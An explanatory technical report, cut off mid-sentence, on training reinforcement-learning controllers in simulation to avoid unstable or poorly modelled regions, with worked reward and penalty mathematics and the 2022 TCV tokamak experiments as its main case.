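# Teaching reinforcement-learning controllers to avoid unstable or poorly modelled regions, and the role of repeated deployment in finding them

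## Background: training a controller in simulation for an unstable machine

Learned-region avoidance trains an automatic controller to keep its machine out of certain conditions. The controller learns by trial and error in a simulator, and engineers penalise it or end the simulation early when it enters one of these conditions. DeepMind, the AI company, and EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, named the technique in 2022 in their work on a fusion device called TCV. In some of the conditions, the machine is hard or impossible to hold steady. In others, the simulator models the machine poorly, so what the controller learns there may be wrong. Identifying these conditions can be harder than writing the penalty.

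### Balancing a pole, and balancing a plasma

A pole that hangs from a hinge comes back to rest after a push. Stand the same pole upright and the smallest tilt lets gravity pull it further over, and the further it leans the harder gravity pulls. For small tilts the growth is exponential. If nobody corrects it, a disturbance of size $x_0$ becomes

$$x(t) = x_0\,e^{\lambda t}$$

after a time $t$, where $\lambda$ is the growth rate, in units of "per second". Its inverse, $1/\lambda$, is the time in which the disturbance grows by a factor of $e$, about 2.7. For a uniform rod one metre long, standing on a hinge, $\lambda$ is about 3.8 per second and the growth time is about a quarter of a second. That is slow enough for a person to balance a broomstick on one hand. Doing so is feedback control: measure the tilt, move the support, measure again.

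A tokamak poses the same problem at much higher speed. DeepMind's *Accelerating fusion science through learned plasma control* (2022) describes the machine as a doughnut-shaped vacuum vessel, surrounded by magnetic coils, that contains a hydrogen plasma hotter than the core of the Sun. A plasma is a gas so hot that electrons have come loose from their nuclei. It conducts electricity, so magnetic fields can hold and move it. TCV (Tokamak à Configuration Variable) is a research tokamak at EPFL with 19 control coils. Physicists call one run of a tokamak a discharge, a pulse or a shot.

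Physicists like to stretch the plasma vertically because a taller cross-section holds more plasma and keeps its heat for longer. *Implications of Vertical Stability Control on the SPARC Tokamak* (2024) states that energy confinement time rises with the 0.7 power of the plasma's elongation, roughly its height divided by its width. On that scaling, stretching a round plasma to an elongation of 1.8 lengthens confinement by about half, other things being equal.

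Coils above and below the plasma stretch it, an arrangement that *Algebraic motion of vertically displacing plasmas* (2017) calls inherently unstable. The two pulls cancel halfway between the coils. Cruz, Moret and colleagues (2014) explain in *An optimal real-time controller for vertical plasma stabilization* that when the plasma on TCV slips slightly down, the lower coils pull it further down, and the pull strengthens as it moves away from equilibrium. The moving plasma also induces currents in the surrounding metal, which oppose the motion until electrical resistance drains them. This slows the drift enough for a fast feedback system to act.

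How quickly a disturbance grows depends on the plasma. One plasma that DeepMind and EPFL controlled in the TCV tokamak in 2022 had a growth rate of about 1,400 per second, so a disturbance grew by a factor of $e$ in about 0.7 milliseconds. Their controller sent new commands 10,000 times a second, or about seven times in that interval. Without correction, a displacement of one millimetre would reach a centimetre in 1.6 milliseconds.

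Kumar, Clauser and colleagues (2026), in *On the feasibility of model-based feedback control of vertical instability growth rate*, calculate growth rates by linearising the equations for the plasma and the conductors around an equilibrium. The growth rate is the real part of the eigenvalue for the vertical motion. It depends on the pressure profile and the current distribution as well as the elongation. A plasma can therefore stay at its target height while its growth rate rises to a dangerous value, and a position measurement alone will not show the rise.

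If vertical control fails, the plasma runs into the top or bottom of the vessel and the discharge ends. This is called a vertical displacement event. It can lead to a disruption, which Lehnen's *Mitigating plasma disruptions* (2022) defines as a fast event leading to the complete loss of thermal and magnetic energy within milliseconds. According to ITER's *Disruption mitigation*, disruptions in ITER, the very large tokamak under construction in France, could severely melt components inside the vessel and cause mechanical strains that shorten the life of the whole machine.

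### Reinforcement learning in outline

Engineers traditionally control a plasma by building separate feedback loops for its current, position and shape, and tuning them so that they do not interfere with one another. Reinforcement learning replaces much of that design work with a search for a controller. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes how this applies to the TCV tokamak.

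The *state* is the full condition of the machine at one moment, including the plasma, the currents in the coils and surrounding metal, and the magnetic field. The controller has no direct access to most of this. It receives an *observation*, which on TCV consists of 92 magnetic and current measurements and the targets for the plasma's current, position and shape. It returns an *action*, which here is a voltage command for each of the 19 coil circuits. The *policy* is the function that turns observations into actions. It is usually a neural network, which has many thousands of numbers that training adjusts.

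After each action the simulator computes the next state, and the training program computes a *reward*, a single number that is high when the plasma is close to its targets. An *episode* is one simulated run. It ends when the time is up or when something has gone wrong. The training algorithm looks for the policy that maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the *discount factor*, is a number no greater than 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, used 0.99 when they trained a policy to balance a real pole on a cart. Their control step was 0.01 seconds, so a reward one second ahead counted for 37% of an immediate one. The 2022 TCV work used the same factor, but a hundred steps there last only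 ten milliseconds. The same number can make a policy far-sighted on one machine and short-sighted on another.

The reward is used only during training. As Tracey and colleagues point out, nothing computes it during a discharge. A trained policy therefore avoids a region only if it learned to do so in training.

### Why the training happens in a simulator

A reinforcement-learning policy learns by trial and error, so an untrained one issues more or less random voltages and soon loses the plasma. Even if the machine could withstand these failures, there would not be enough operating time to train on it. According to DeepMind, TCV sustains a plasma for up to three seconds and then needs 15 minutes to cool down and reset. EPFL's *Running a fusion experiment* gives a typical discharge as around two seconds and the average as 30 experiments a day, four days a week. That is about one minute of plasma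 per operating day, shared among several research groups.

Tokamak simulators are slow, but engineers can run many copies at once. The simulator that Tracey and colleagues used takes about two seconds to compute a typical step of 0.1 milliseconds, so a one-second episode takes around five hours. They ran 1,000 copies in parallel. One of their more complicated tasks took about 40 hours of training in the standard set-up, or very roughly 8,000 seconds of simulated plasma. TCV would need more than 130 operating days to produce as much, and a half-trained policy would be controlling the plasma for much of that time. On DIII-D, a mid-size tokamak in San Diego, Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) trained each controller in less than 24 hours on 512 processor threads.

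### From the simulator to the machine

No simulator is exact. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate two things that people often run together. One is the difference between the simulated and the real environment. The other is the difference in how a given policy performs in each:

$$G(\pi) = \left| J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi) \right|$$

Here $J$ is the expected total discounted reward of the policy $\pi$. In this report, *sim-to-real gap* means the second quantity, the gap in performance.

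Since the sim-to-real gap depends on the policy, a simulator can be badly wrong about some states and still produce a policy that works, provided the policy never takes the machine into them. Learned-region avoidance relies on this. But Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy may do very well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's inaccuracies. If a modelling error makes a state appear more rewarding than it is, training will tend to steer the policy there more often than chance would.

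The usual remedy is *domain randomisation*, in which engineers vary the simulator's uncertain parameters from one episode to the next so that the policy has to work across their whole range. For some of their DIII-D controllers, Subbotin and colleagues started episodes with central electron temperatures between 1,000 and 5,000 electronvolts and shifted the initial coil currents by up to 100 amperes in either direction. They say that the range of variation defines where the controller is robust, and that control becomes less precise outside it. Randomisation covers only what the simulator has a parameter for, however wide the ranges are. Aljalbout and colleagues list wear and heat among the effects that simulators often leave out.

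*Zero-shot transfer* means running a policy on the machine with no further training after simulation. The term does not imply that the policy will work there. Xu and Tran first trained a policy to keep a pole upright on a cart. It worked on the hardware without further training, and recovered when someone tapped the pole up to about 14 degrees from vertical. They then trained a second policy to swing the pole up from hanging. It succeeded in simulation, but in the laboratory it broke a plastic wheel on the cart, and they had to stop after about two seconds. The motor voltage had gone from −6.5 to +9.1 volts within 0.02 seconds, and reversals like this made the cart slip.

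Xu and Tran changed the training by adding a filter that smooths the commands and trying several schemes of domain randomisation. They ran all the resulting policies on the cart, and the only one that worked had been trained with three motor parameters varied by 5%. Policies trained with 10% variation in more parameters failed on the hardware, though some had swung the pole up in every undisturbed simulation.

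The successful policy counts as zero-shot transfer because nobody trained it on data from the cart. But Xu and Tran had already learned a good deal from running earlier policies on the hardware, and had lost a wheel in the process. A *deployment cycle* is one round of training a policy, running it on the machine, studying the result, and changing the reward, the simulator or the data before training again. "Zero-shot" describes a single policy within a cycle. A team can go through twenty cycles and truthfully report zero-shot transfer in every one, so the label doesn't show how much the engineers learned from earlier failures.

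### Two kinds of region to avoid

Tracey and colleagues mention that reward terms can steer a policy away from states that are "undesirable or less well modeled by the simulator". Engineers find undesirable states and poorly modeled ones in different ways.

If the simulator has the physics right, calculation can find the regions where the real machine is dangerous. Kumar and colleagues did this for ARC, a fusion power plant that exists only as a design. They ran 24 simulations of a controller that could use only coils outside the vessel. The controller was built on an explicit stability model, not trained by reinforcement learning. It lost control in 17% of the simulations, and the failures occurred at the highest growth rates and under actuator limits. These results indicate where not to operate before the machine is built, but they are only as good as the model behind them, and tests on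 existing tokamaks are still to come.

A region where the simulator is wrong is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a robot's battery voltage sags under heavy load, and Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulators rarely model this. The real motors then deliver less torque than the simulated motors did in training, but the robot may do nothing worse than move sluggishly. More episodes in the same simulator will not reveal the error, because every episode contains it. To find it, engineers have to compare the simulator with a more detailed model or with measurements from the machine. Those measurements may come from a new deployment, but they may also be years old, so engineers may be able to find such regions without training, deploying and retraining.

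The two kinds overlap when the danger comes from an effect that the simulator omits, as with the broken wheel. Rapid voltage reversals were harmful on the real cart but harmless in the simulated one, whose equations did not include wheel slip, so training gave the policy no reason to avoid them. Such cases seem to be the best argument for learning from deployment, but even here the evidence is mixed. After the accident, Xu and Tran added moderate noise to the simulated signals and saw the same violent switching. If they had run that test first, they would have seen the switching before the wheel broke, but the simulation would not have shown that a wheel could break.

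## How penalties and early termination keep a controller out of a region

A tokamak controller has to keep the plasma's boundary, position and current close to their targets at the same time, but training needs a single measure of its performance. Errors in centimetres and kiloamperes can't be added directly, so engineers convert each error into a score between 0 and 1 and combine the scores. To keep the controller out of a region, they can add another score, a rule that ends the episode, or both.

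### From errors to one reward

For their DIII-D controllers, Subbotin and colleagues chose two reference points for each error. An error at the "good" point scores 1, and an error at the "bad" point scores 0.1. The score of any error $\Delta$ follows a smooth curve through the two:

$$f(\Delta)=\min\left(1,\ \frac{2}{1+19^{x}}\right),\qquad x=\frac{\Delta-\Delta_{\text{good}}}{\Delta_{\text{bad}}-\Delta_{\text{good}}}$$

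They put "good" at 0 and "bad" at 8 centimetres. A plasma boundary that is off by 1 centimetre then scores 0.82, one off by 4 scores 0.37, and one off by 16 scores less than 0.01. Tracey and colleagues used the same kind of curve on TCV and describe how the choice of points affects training. If the points are tight, an untrained policy gets hardly any reward and little indication of how to improve. If they are loose, it gets reward easily but gains little by being precise.

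Both teams combine the scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$ with a weighted SmoothMax:

$$\text{SmoothMax}=\frac{\sum_{i} w_i\, s_i\, e^{\alpha s_i}}{\sum_{i} w_i\, e^{\alpha s_i}}$$

The weights $w_i$ set the importance of each score. With $\alpha=0$ the function is an ordinary weighted average. A negative $\alpha$ shifts the emphasis to the lowest score, so despite its name the function behaves like a soft minimum. Subbotin and colleagues used $\alpha=-5$, which combines equally weighted scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 into 0.24, whereas their average is 0.67. A policy therefore can't make up for one bad error by doing well on the others. According to Tracey and colleagues, a strongly negative $\alpha$ harms exploration because it leaves little incentive to improve anything except the worst score.

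The same curve can score how well the controller avoids a region. $\Delta$ is now the distance from the region instead of from a target, and "good" is the larger of the two reference points. The score is 1 at a comfortable distance and drops towards 0 as the machine approaches and enters the region. If two other scores are perfect and the region's score is 0, SmoothMax with $\alpha=-5$ and equal weights gives 0.013, so the controller earns almost no reward for that step. Tracey and colleagues note that a score may have more than one peak. It can be high on both sides of an unwanted band and low inside it, which suits a quantity that may pass through the band but should not stay there.

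These scores can depend on any quantity in the simulator, even one the real machine has no sensor for. On DIII-D, the reward depended on the exact simulated boundary, the plasma's magnetic centre and its X-point, a place where the field that shapes the plasma vanishes. The policy received only noisy magnetic signals and coil currents. A second neural network, the *critic*, estimated future reward during training and had access to the exact values and their rates of change. Subbotin and colleagues found that training was about twice as fast with this extra information. Both the reward and the critic are used only during training.

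The policy still has to detect from its own measurements that the system is approaching the region. If a state inside the region and a state outside it produce the same readings, a policy that reacts only to current readings must treat them alike. It can avoid both or risk entering both, but no reward term will let it distinguish them.

### Ending the episode at a limit

A termination condition stops the simulation when a quantity crosses a limit. Subbotin and colleagues ended an episode when the plasma's shape was more than 16 centimetres from its target. They say they did this to make training easier, and they mention no penalty for crossing the limit.

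Early termination can teach a policy to avoid a region even without a penalty. If every step gives a reward between 0 and 1, a policy that ends its episode early loses the reward from the remaining steps. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) notes that when an outside observer may stop the run, a policy can collect more reward by surviving longer, even though avoiding termination and maximising reward look like competing goals.

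Early termination also saves computing time, because it avoids simulating states that a good policy would never visit. Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa (2019) studied this in *Mo' States Mo' Problems*, using what they call emergency stops. They recorded which states an expert policy visits, ended training episodes whenever the learner left that set, and gave no reward afterwards. In a small grid world, they removed the half of the states that the expert was least likely to visit. Learning became much faster, and final performance fell only slightly. In a pendulum task, the unrestricted learner began by spinning the pendulum as fast as it could and only eventually learned to balance it. Limiting the allowed states, including the pendulum's speed, stopped this behaviour early.

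They also put a ceiling on what such a restriction can cost. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an episode has $H$ steps, the best policy inside the restricted set falls short of the expert by at most

$$H\sum_{s\ \text{excluded}} h(s)$$

where $h(s)$ is the probability that the expert visits state $s$ during an episode. Suppose these probabilities add up to 0.01 and an episode has 1,000 steps. The loss is then at most 10, out of a possible total of 1,000. The bound compares the policy only with the expert, however. If a much better way of running the machine lies outside the expert's habits, the learner will not find it.

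### How large the penalty must be

Losing future reward is sometimes not enough to keep a policy out of a region. Suppose a policy earns $r$ per step outside the region and $r+b$ inside it, perhaps because the plasma there is slightly closer to its target shape. Each step inside has a probability $p$ of termination, which incurs a penalty $P$.

One step inside gains $b$. With probability $p$ it also loses $P$ and everything that the policy would have earned afterwards, which is $\gamma r+\gamma^2 r+\dots=\gamma r/(1-\gamma)$. Staying out is better when the expected loss is larger than the gain:

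$$p\left(P+\frac{\gamma r}{1-\gamma}\right)>b
\qquad\text{or}\qquad
P>\frac{b}{p}-\frac{\gamma r}{1-\gamma}$$

The second form follows on dividing by $p$, so it needs $p$ to be above zero. Comparing a policy that never enters with one that stays inside until termination gives the same result, because the condition

$$\frac{r}{1-\gamma}>\frac{r+b-pP}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

simplifies to it.

With $r=0.8$, $b=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the discounted future reward lost is 79.2. The table gives the break-even penalty for several values of $p$, and the chance that a controller running at 10,000 steps per second would lose the plasma within one second if it stayed in the region.

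| Chance of termination per step, $p$ | Chance of failure within one second | Penalty needed to keep the policy out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | practically certain | none |
| 0.001 | more than 99.9% | above 20.8 |
| 0.0001 | 63% | above 920.8 |
| 0.00001 | about 10% | above 9,920.8 |
| 0 | 0 | no penalty is large enough |

At $p=0.01$ the loss of future reward is enough to keep the controller out. At $p=0.001$ the plasma would last a tenth of a second on average, so a one-second discharge would almost certainly fail. But if the penalty is below 20.8, the best policy by the measure used in training is still to enter the region. At this discount factor, rewards more than a few hundredths of a second ahead count for almost nothing, so a tenth of a second of slightly better plasma outweighs the loss of the rest of the discharge. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.999 would increase the value of the lost future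 reward to 799, and the penalty would be unnecessary at $p=0.001$.

All this assumes that $r$ is positive. Many reward functions instead subtract for errors or energy use, so rewards are typically negative and at best zero. Termination then avoids further negative rewards, and the formula's term for lost future reward changes sign. With $r=-0.2$, the termination penalty must exceed 19.8 to keep the policy from learning to terminate, even if the region offers no bonus ($b=0$).

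*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) traces the problem to the convention that a terminated episode earns zero from then on, which is worse than a positive reward but better than a negative one. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) shows the effect on an inverted pendulum. With negative rewards, early termination created a false optimum in which the controller ended the episode as soon as it could. The usual remedies are a penalty on termination or an "alive bonus", a constant reward for every step the episode continues. Scoring each step between 0 and 1 gives much the same protection, because no step can lower the total reward.

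Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, reduce the problem to a chain of four states. From the start, one action leads directly to an unsafe end state and another leads to the goal in two steps. With a charge of 1 per step, including the step into the unsafe state, the unsafe route costs 1 and the safe route costs 2, so the best policy is to fail. A charge of more than 2 for entering the unsafe state reverses the choice. For the general case they derive a threshold for the reward at unsafe states:

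$$\bar R_{\min}=\min\left\{R_{\min},\ (R_{\min}-R_{\max})\frac{D}{C}\right\}$$

$R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest ordinary rewards. $D$ is the longest expected time any policy takes to reach an end state, and $C$, between 0 and 1, measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely. In the chain without randomness, $D$ is 2 and $C$ is 1, which gives −2, as expected. When the outcome depends mostly on chance, $C$ shrinks and the penalty has to grow.

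Choosing an enormous penalty would avoid the calculation, but it can slow training. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested penalties between 0 and 5 in a grid world with lava, where a quarter of the moves went in a random direction, and found that training took longer to settle with larger penalties. They therefore recommend the smallest sufficient penalty, and let the learner estimate it from the best and worst values it has seen so far. But their algorithm applies the penalty only in states that somebody has already labelled unsafe.

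### When the simulator omits the failure

The bottom row of the table describes a simulator that has no equation for the failure. On the real machine the region may destroy the plasma within milliseconds, but in training $p$ is zero. The break-even condition then reads

$$0>b$$

which is false for every positive $b$. The engineers can raise $P$ from 20 to a million and training will still favour the same policy, because no simulated episode ever incurs the penalty.

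Penalising the region itself does help. If each simulated step inside it incurs a penalty $c$, staying out is better whenever $c$ is larger than $b$, whether or not anything fails there. Engineers can use the simulator to work out how large $c$ must be, since $b$ is a simulated quantity. But they need another source to tell them where to apply the penalty, because simulated runs inside the region look at least as good as runs outside it. That source could be a failed deployment, a more detailed model, old measurements or an engineer's knowledge of how a power supply misbehaves.

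Xu and Tran's broken wheel is an example of this pattern. Penalizing slipping would not have changed their policy, but the smoothing filter acted on the motor commands, which the simulator did represent.

A simulator that understates a danger is much easier to deal with than one that omits it. If the true chance of termination is 0.01 per step and the simulated chance is 0.0001, losing future reward is no longer enough to keep the policy away, but adding a penalty of 1,000 still is. Domain randomisation can also help by including some episodes in which the danger is greater.

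A rough estimate of the region's boundary may not be enough. The reward in this example is higher inside the region, and if it also rises on the way there, the best policy will often run the machine right along the edge of the penalised zone. If that edge is drawn slightly too far in, the machine will run inside the region that is actually dangerous, which on most machines is a worse mistake than losing some performance by drawing the edge too far out.

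Formal safety guarantees depend on the same outside information. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) proves that a sufficiently penalised policy will choose safe actions even though it plans with an imperfect model. The proof requires the engineer to specify which states count as violations. It also requires the model to be *calibrated*, meaning that it predicts a set of possible next states that always includes the true one. If a simulator leaves out a failure, the true next state is missing from the set and the proof no longer applies.

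### Warnings before the limit

Even a failure that the simulator represents correctly may come too late to influence the policy. Subbotin and colleagues define the planning horizon as $\Delta t/(1-\gamma)$, where $\Delta t$ is the length of a control step. They trained with 1-millisecond steps and $\gamma=0.9$, which gives a horizon of 10 milliseconds. The 2022 TCV work used shorter steps and a higher discount factor, which give the same horizon.

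At the TCV settings, an event 50 milliseconds ahead is 500 steps away and has a weight of $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.0066. A penalty of 100 therefore counts for only 0.66 when the policy makes the decision that leads to it. If a manoeuvre gains 0.1 per step for those 500 steps and then inevitably ends the episode, the terminal penalty would have to exceed about 1,430 to make the manoeuvre unattractive, with $r=0.8$ as before.

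Such delays occur because a machine can be beyond rescue before it crosses any limit. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a car that has not yet hit a pedestrian but is too close and too fast to stop. They call such a state *irrecoverable*. It is not a violation itself, but every possible sequence of actions leads to one. If the violation always follows within $H^*$ steps, and the policy pays $C$ on every step after it, the policy will keep out of irrecoverable states when

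$$C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}}-r_{\max}$$

The proof compares the highest return a doomed policy can get with the lowest return a safe one can get. The doomed policy receives at most $r_{\max}$ per step for $H^*$ steps and then a penalty of $C$ on every later step, while the safe policy always receives at least $r_{\min}$ per step. For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, $C$ must be above 0.11 if $H^*$ is 10 and above 151 if $H^*$ is 500.

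Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, reach a similar result for a penalty applied once. In their formula, the required penalty grows exponentially with the time to failure divided by the policy's horizon. A larger penalty does not harm the best policy in theory, but they note that an arbitrarily large one may lead to poor exploration or numerical trouble in practice, so the smallest sufficient penalty is still the better choice.

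A graded penalty avoids these huge numbers. If the score begins to fall some distance before the limit, the policy is penalised at the time of the decision. In the manoeuvre above, subtracting 0.15 per step from the start would immediately outweigh the gain of 0.1, without any penalty at the end. The termination condition can then serve as a backstop. Engineers could instead lengthen the horizon. With $\gamma=0.999$, the event 500 steps ahead has a weight of 0.61, but the critic would have to predict rewards over a stretch ten times as long.

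### Changing the best policy on purpose

Much of the theory of reward shaping aims to leave the best policy alone. Engineers often add rewards to guide a learner towards a distant goal, and a careless addition can make it pursue the guidance instead of the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of addition that avoids this. They assign each state a *potential* $\Phi(s)$, which can be any function of the state, and for a move from $s$ to $s'$ they add

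$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Over an episode of $T$ steps the discounted additions cancel in pairs and leave

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The policy doesn't affect its starting state, so this term shifts every policy's total equally and leaves their ranking unchanged. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without more knowledge of the problem, any other kind of addition, apart from rescaling the reward, may make a worse policy look best.

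This kind of shaping is the wrong tool for keeping a policy out of a region. Suppose the potential is −10 inside the region and 0 outside, with $\gamma=0.99$. The shaping reward is −9.9 for entering, +0.1 for each further step inside, and +10 for leaving. The discounted total is zero whether the policy leaves after one step or never leaves. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that, for common learning algorithms, adding these rewards has the same effect as starting the learner with $\Phi$ as its initial estimate of each state's value. A learner that starts with a low estimate for the region will explore it later, then correct the estimate from experience. If the simulator wrongly makes the region look attractive, experience in the simulator will make the estimate too high.

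An avoidance term has to impose a loss of reward that the policy cannot recover. It is meant to change which policy is best in the simulator, because the policy that would otherwise be best there is not the best one for the machine. In fusion control, "reward shaping" covers both this use and changes meant to make training easier. Tracey and colleagues, for example, move the "good" and "bad" points for a tracking error, and they expect many choices to be roughly equivalent in theory and to affect mainly how easily training finds a good policy. A term that keeps the machine away from a badly modelled region changes the best policy itself, so putting it in the wrong place makes the controller worse.

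### Fixed penalties and explicit constraints

Choosing a penalty means putting a price on failure in the same units as tracking accuracy. Many engineers would rather state a limit directly. A *constrained Markov decision process* lets them do so, by keeping reward and cost apart:

$$\max_\pi\ J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d$$

Here $J_r$ is the expected discounted reward of the policy $\pi$, $J_c$ is its expected discounted cost, for example one unit for each entry into the region, and $d$ is the allowed amount. A common way to solve the problem is to maximise

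$$J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi)-d\bigr)$$

and to adjust $\lambda$ during training, raising it while the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it when there is room to spare. The constraint becomes a penalty again, but the algorithm now looks for its size.

Whether this helps depends on the limit $d$. Massiani and colleagues prove that when $d=0$, so that no failure is acceptable, a large enough fixed penalty works just as well. Once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, every optimal policy of the penalised problem avoids failure wherever it can be avoided, and collects as much reward as any policy that does so. The proof assumes deterministic dynamics and an upper bound on the time between the point of no return and the failure.

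For a limit above zero, the equivalence no longer holds, and they give a small example. A system has a safe action that earns nothing and a risky one that earns a reward and then leads to failure. With a discount factor of 0.1 and a limit of 0.01, the best permitted policy takes the risky action 10% of the time. No fixed penalty singles out that policy. With a penalty below 10, the best policy always takes the risky action, and with a penalty above 10, it never does. At exactly 10, both actions are worth the same, so any mixture is optimal, including one that always fails. So an engineer who can tolerate one failure in a hundred runs can't rely on a penalty to achieve that rate, even if an algorithm finds the right value of $\lambda$.

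These results concern exact optimal policies, which trained networks only approximate. In experiments, explicit constraints have not been clearly safer than penalties. Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained a simulated robot to reach a goal among obstacles, and ended the episode at every collision. They compared their learned penalty with two constrained methods, with the cost limit set to zero, and report that earlier methods often violated the safety constraints while theirs learned to complete the task with few collisions. Thomas and colleagues also report far fewer violations for their penalised, model-based method than for several constrained ones on simulated walking and running robots. Both teams were testing their own methods, but Massiani and colleagues cite a separate benchmark in which simple penalties also did better than a leading constrained algorithm.

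*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (2023) suggests one reason. Constrained methods usually train a separate estimate of future cost, and to learn it they must visit unsafe states, which may be rare. These visits only use up training time in a simulator, but each one is a failure on a real machine.

Constraints do not help with failures that the simulator doesn't produce either. If the cost counts failures and the simulator never produces one, $J_c$ is zero for every policy, the limit is satisfied from the start, and $\lambda$ falls to zero. A cost for entering a region would work, but someone has to specify the region, as with a penalty. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) instead increases the cost to allow for errors in a learned model. Its central theorem is that any policy within the limit under this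 increased cost is also safe in the real environment. However, the theoretical version of the penalty is often too conservative for practical use or impossible to compute for systems with many variables.

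## The 2022 TCV experiments, where the method was named

On TCV, engineers chose the regions to avoid and wrote them into the training by hand. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) named this practice "learned-region avoidance" in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, while explaining why policies trained only in simulation worked on the real machine. They describe their simulator as generally accurate but with "known regions where the dynamics are known to be poorly represented", and they used rewards and termination conditions to keep the policies out of those regions. They also used both to keep the policies away from states that the simulator modelled well enough but that could strain or overload the machine.

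### The policy and the simulator

Two of TCV's 19 control circuits are ohmic circuits, which drive the current in the plasma. Eight feed the E coils on the inner side of the vessel, eight feed the F coils on the outer side, and one feeds a coil inside the vessel for fast vertical control. The 92 measurements come from 34 wire loops that sense magnetic flux, 38 magnetic field probes, the current sensors on the 19 circuits, and a separate reading of the difference between the two ohmic currents.

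The policy sends new voltages 10,000 times a second. Signal processing and logging take up half of each cycle, which leaves the neural network 50 microseconds to compute its commands. Degrave and colleagues therefore kept the policy small, at about 266,000 parameters. The critic never runs on the machine, so they could give it about 718,000 parameters and a memory of earlier time steps. Training with a critic that had no memory produced clearly worse policies, even when that critic was nearly five times as large.

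The simulator, FGE, calculates the currents in the coils and the vessel from circuit equations. It finds the plasma's shape by balancing the plasma's pressure against the magnetic force on it, assuming the plasma is symmetric around the torus. It describes the plasma's interior with a few adjustable parameters rather than calculating how heat and current spread through it.

The team varied three of these between episodes: the plasma's electrical resistance, its pressure, and how strongly the current concentrates at the centre. They took the ranges from experimental data. They also added noise to the sensors and a random offset to the power supplies. The policy never received the sampled values, so it had to work across the whole range. Training this way also covered some physics that FGE lacks. For example, the simulator has no model of a heating beam, but a beam raises the plasma's pressure,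 and the policy had trained at many pressures.

For each policy, 5,000 copies of the simulator ran in parallel, usually for one to three days. Most episodes lasted one simulated second. According to Tracey and colleagues, the default reward gave the maximum score for a shape error of 5 millimetres or less and 0.1 for an error of 5 centimetres. On that curve, an error of 2 centimetres scores about 0.54.

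### What the policies did on TCV

The first test took a plasma through the main phases of a discharge. A conventional controller started the plasma and handed control to the policy after 0.0872 seconds. The policy then raised the plasma current from 110 to 150 kiloamperes, stretched the plasma from an elongation of 1.24 to 1.44, and moved it vertically by 10 centimetres. Next it *diverted* the plasma, which means an X-point set the plasma's boundary instead of the wall. Finally it reversed the changes and ramped the current down. The team considered errors of up to 5 kiloamperes and 2 centimetres reasonable, and the policy stayed well within both.

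The other tests each aimed at a shape that physicists want to study. The errors below are root-mean-square values.

| Plasma | Error in plasma current | Error in shape |
|---|---|---|
| Full sequence of phases | 0.62 kA | 0.75 cm |
| Elongation of 1.9 | 1.2 kA | 1.6 cm |
| Shape proposed for ITER, with beam heating | 2.6 kA | 1.4 cm |
| Negative triangularity (a D-shaped cross-section with its flat side facing outwards) | 3.5 kA | 1.3 cm |
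| Snowflake (two X-points brought close together, which spreads the exhaust heat) | 0.50 kA | 0.65 cm |

The team also held two separate plasmas in the vessel at once, for the full 200 milliseconds of the test.

The plasma with an elongation of 1.9 was the hardest to keep in place. At an elongation of 1.44, the growth rate was 150 per second, so a disturbance took 67 control steps to grow by a factor of $e$. At 1.9, the growth rate was above 1,400 per second, and the same growth took about seven steps. Degrave and colleagues calculated these rates rather than measured them directly. They reconstructed the plasma from magnetic measurements after each discharge, then used a linearised version of the simulator's equations. The shape errors come from the same kind of reconstruction, which typically locates the boundary to within about a centimetre, so the differences between the smallest errors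 in the table mean little.

Each row describes a single discharge. The evidence on repeatability comes from one pair of discharges in which the team ran the same policy. The plasmas behaved similarly until the beam heating came on in the second discharge.

In another test, the team rewarded a policy only for holding the plasma's position and current, and left the shape open. The policy made the plasma round. A round plasma has a negative growth rate, so small vertical disturbances die away by themselves. FGE models vertical instability well, and an unstable plasma is harder to keep on target in simulation, so the ordinary reward was enough to steer the policy away from instability without a term for it. The regions described below needed explicit terms because the ordinary reward did not steer the policy away from them.

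### Coil currents near zero

When the current in one of TCV's coils changes direction, the coil's power supply can stick if the controller requests too low a voltage. The supply then delivers no current for an extended period, so the plasma loses part of the field that shapes it, and control may become less precise or less stable.

The simulated supplies have a fixed delay, a fixed bias and a random offset, but they never stick. A policy can therefore let a simulated current drift slowly through zero without being penalised. If it does the same on TCV, the coil may stop responding, a situation the policy never encountered in training. Penalising sticking itself would have had no effect in simulation. Degrave and colleagues found the behaviour hard to model, so they penalised the coil currents at which it happens, those near 0 amperes, whatever voltage the policy requests.

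A coil can't always stay on one side of zero, because the target plasma may require its current to change direction. The policy can only reduce the time it spends near zero. If resistance and the influence of other circuits are left aside, a voltage $V$ changes the current in a coil of inductance $L$ at the rate $V/L$. Crossing a penalised band from $-w$ to $+w$ then takes

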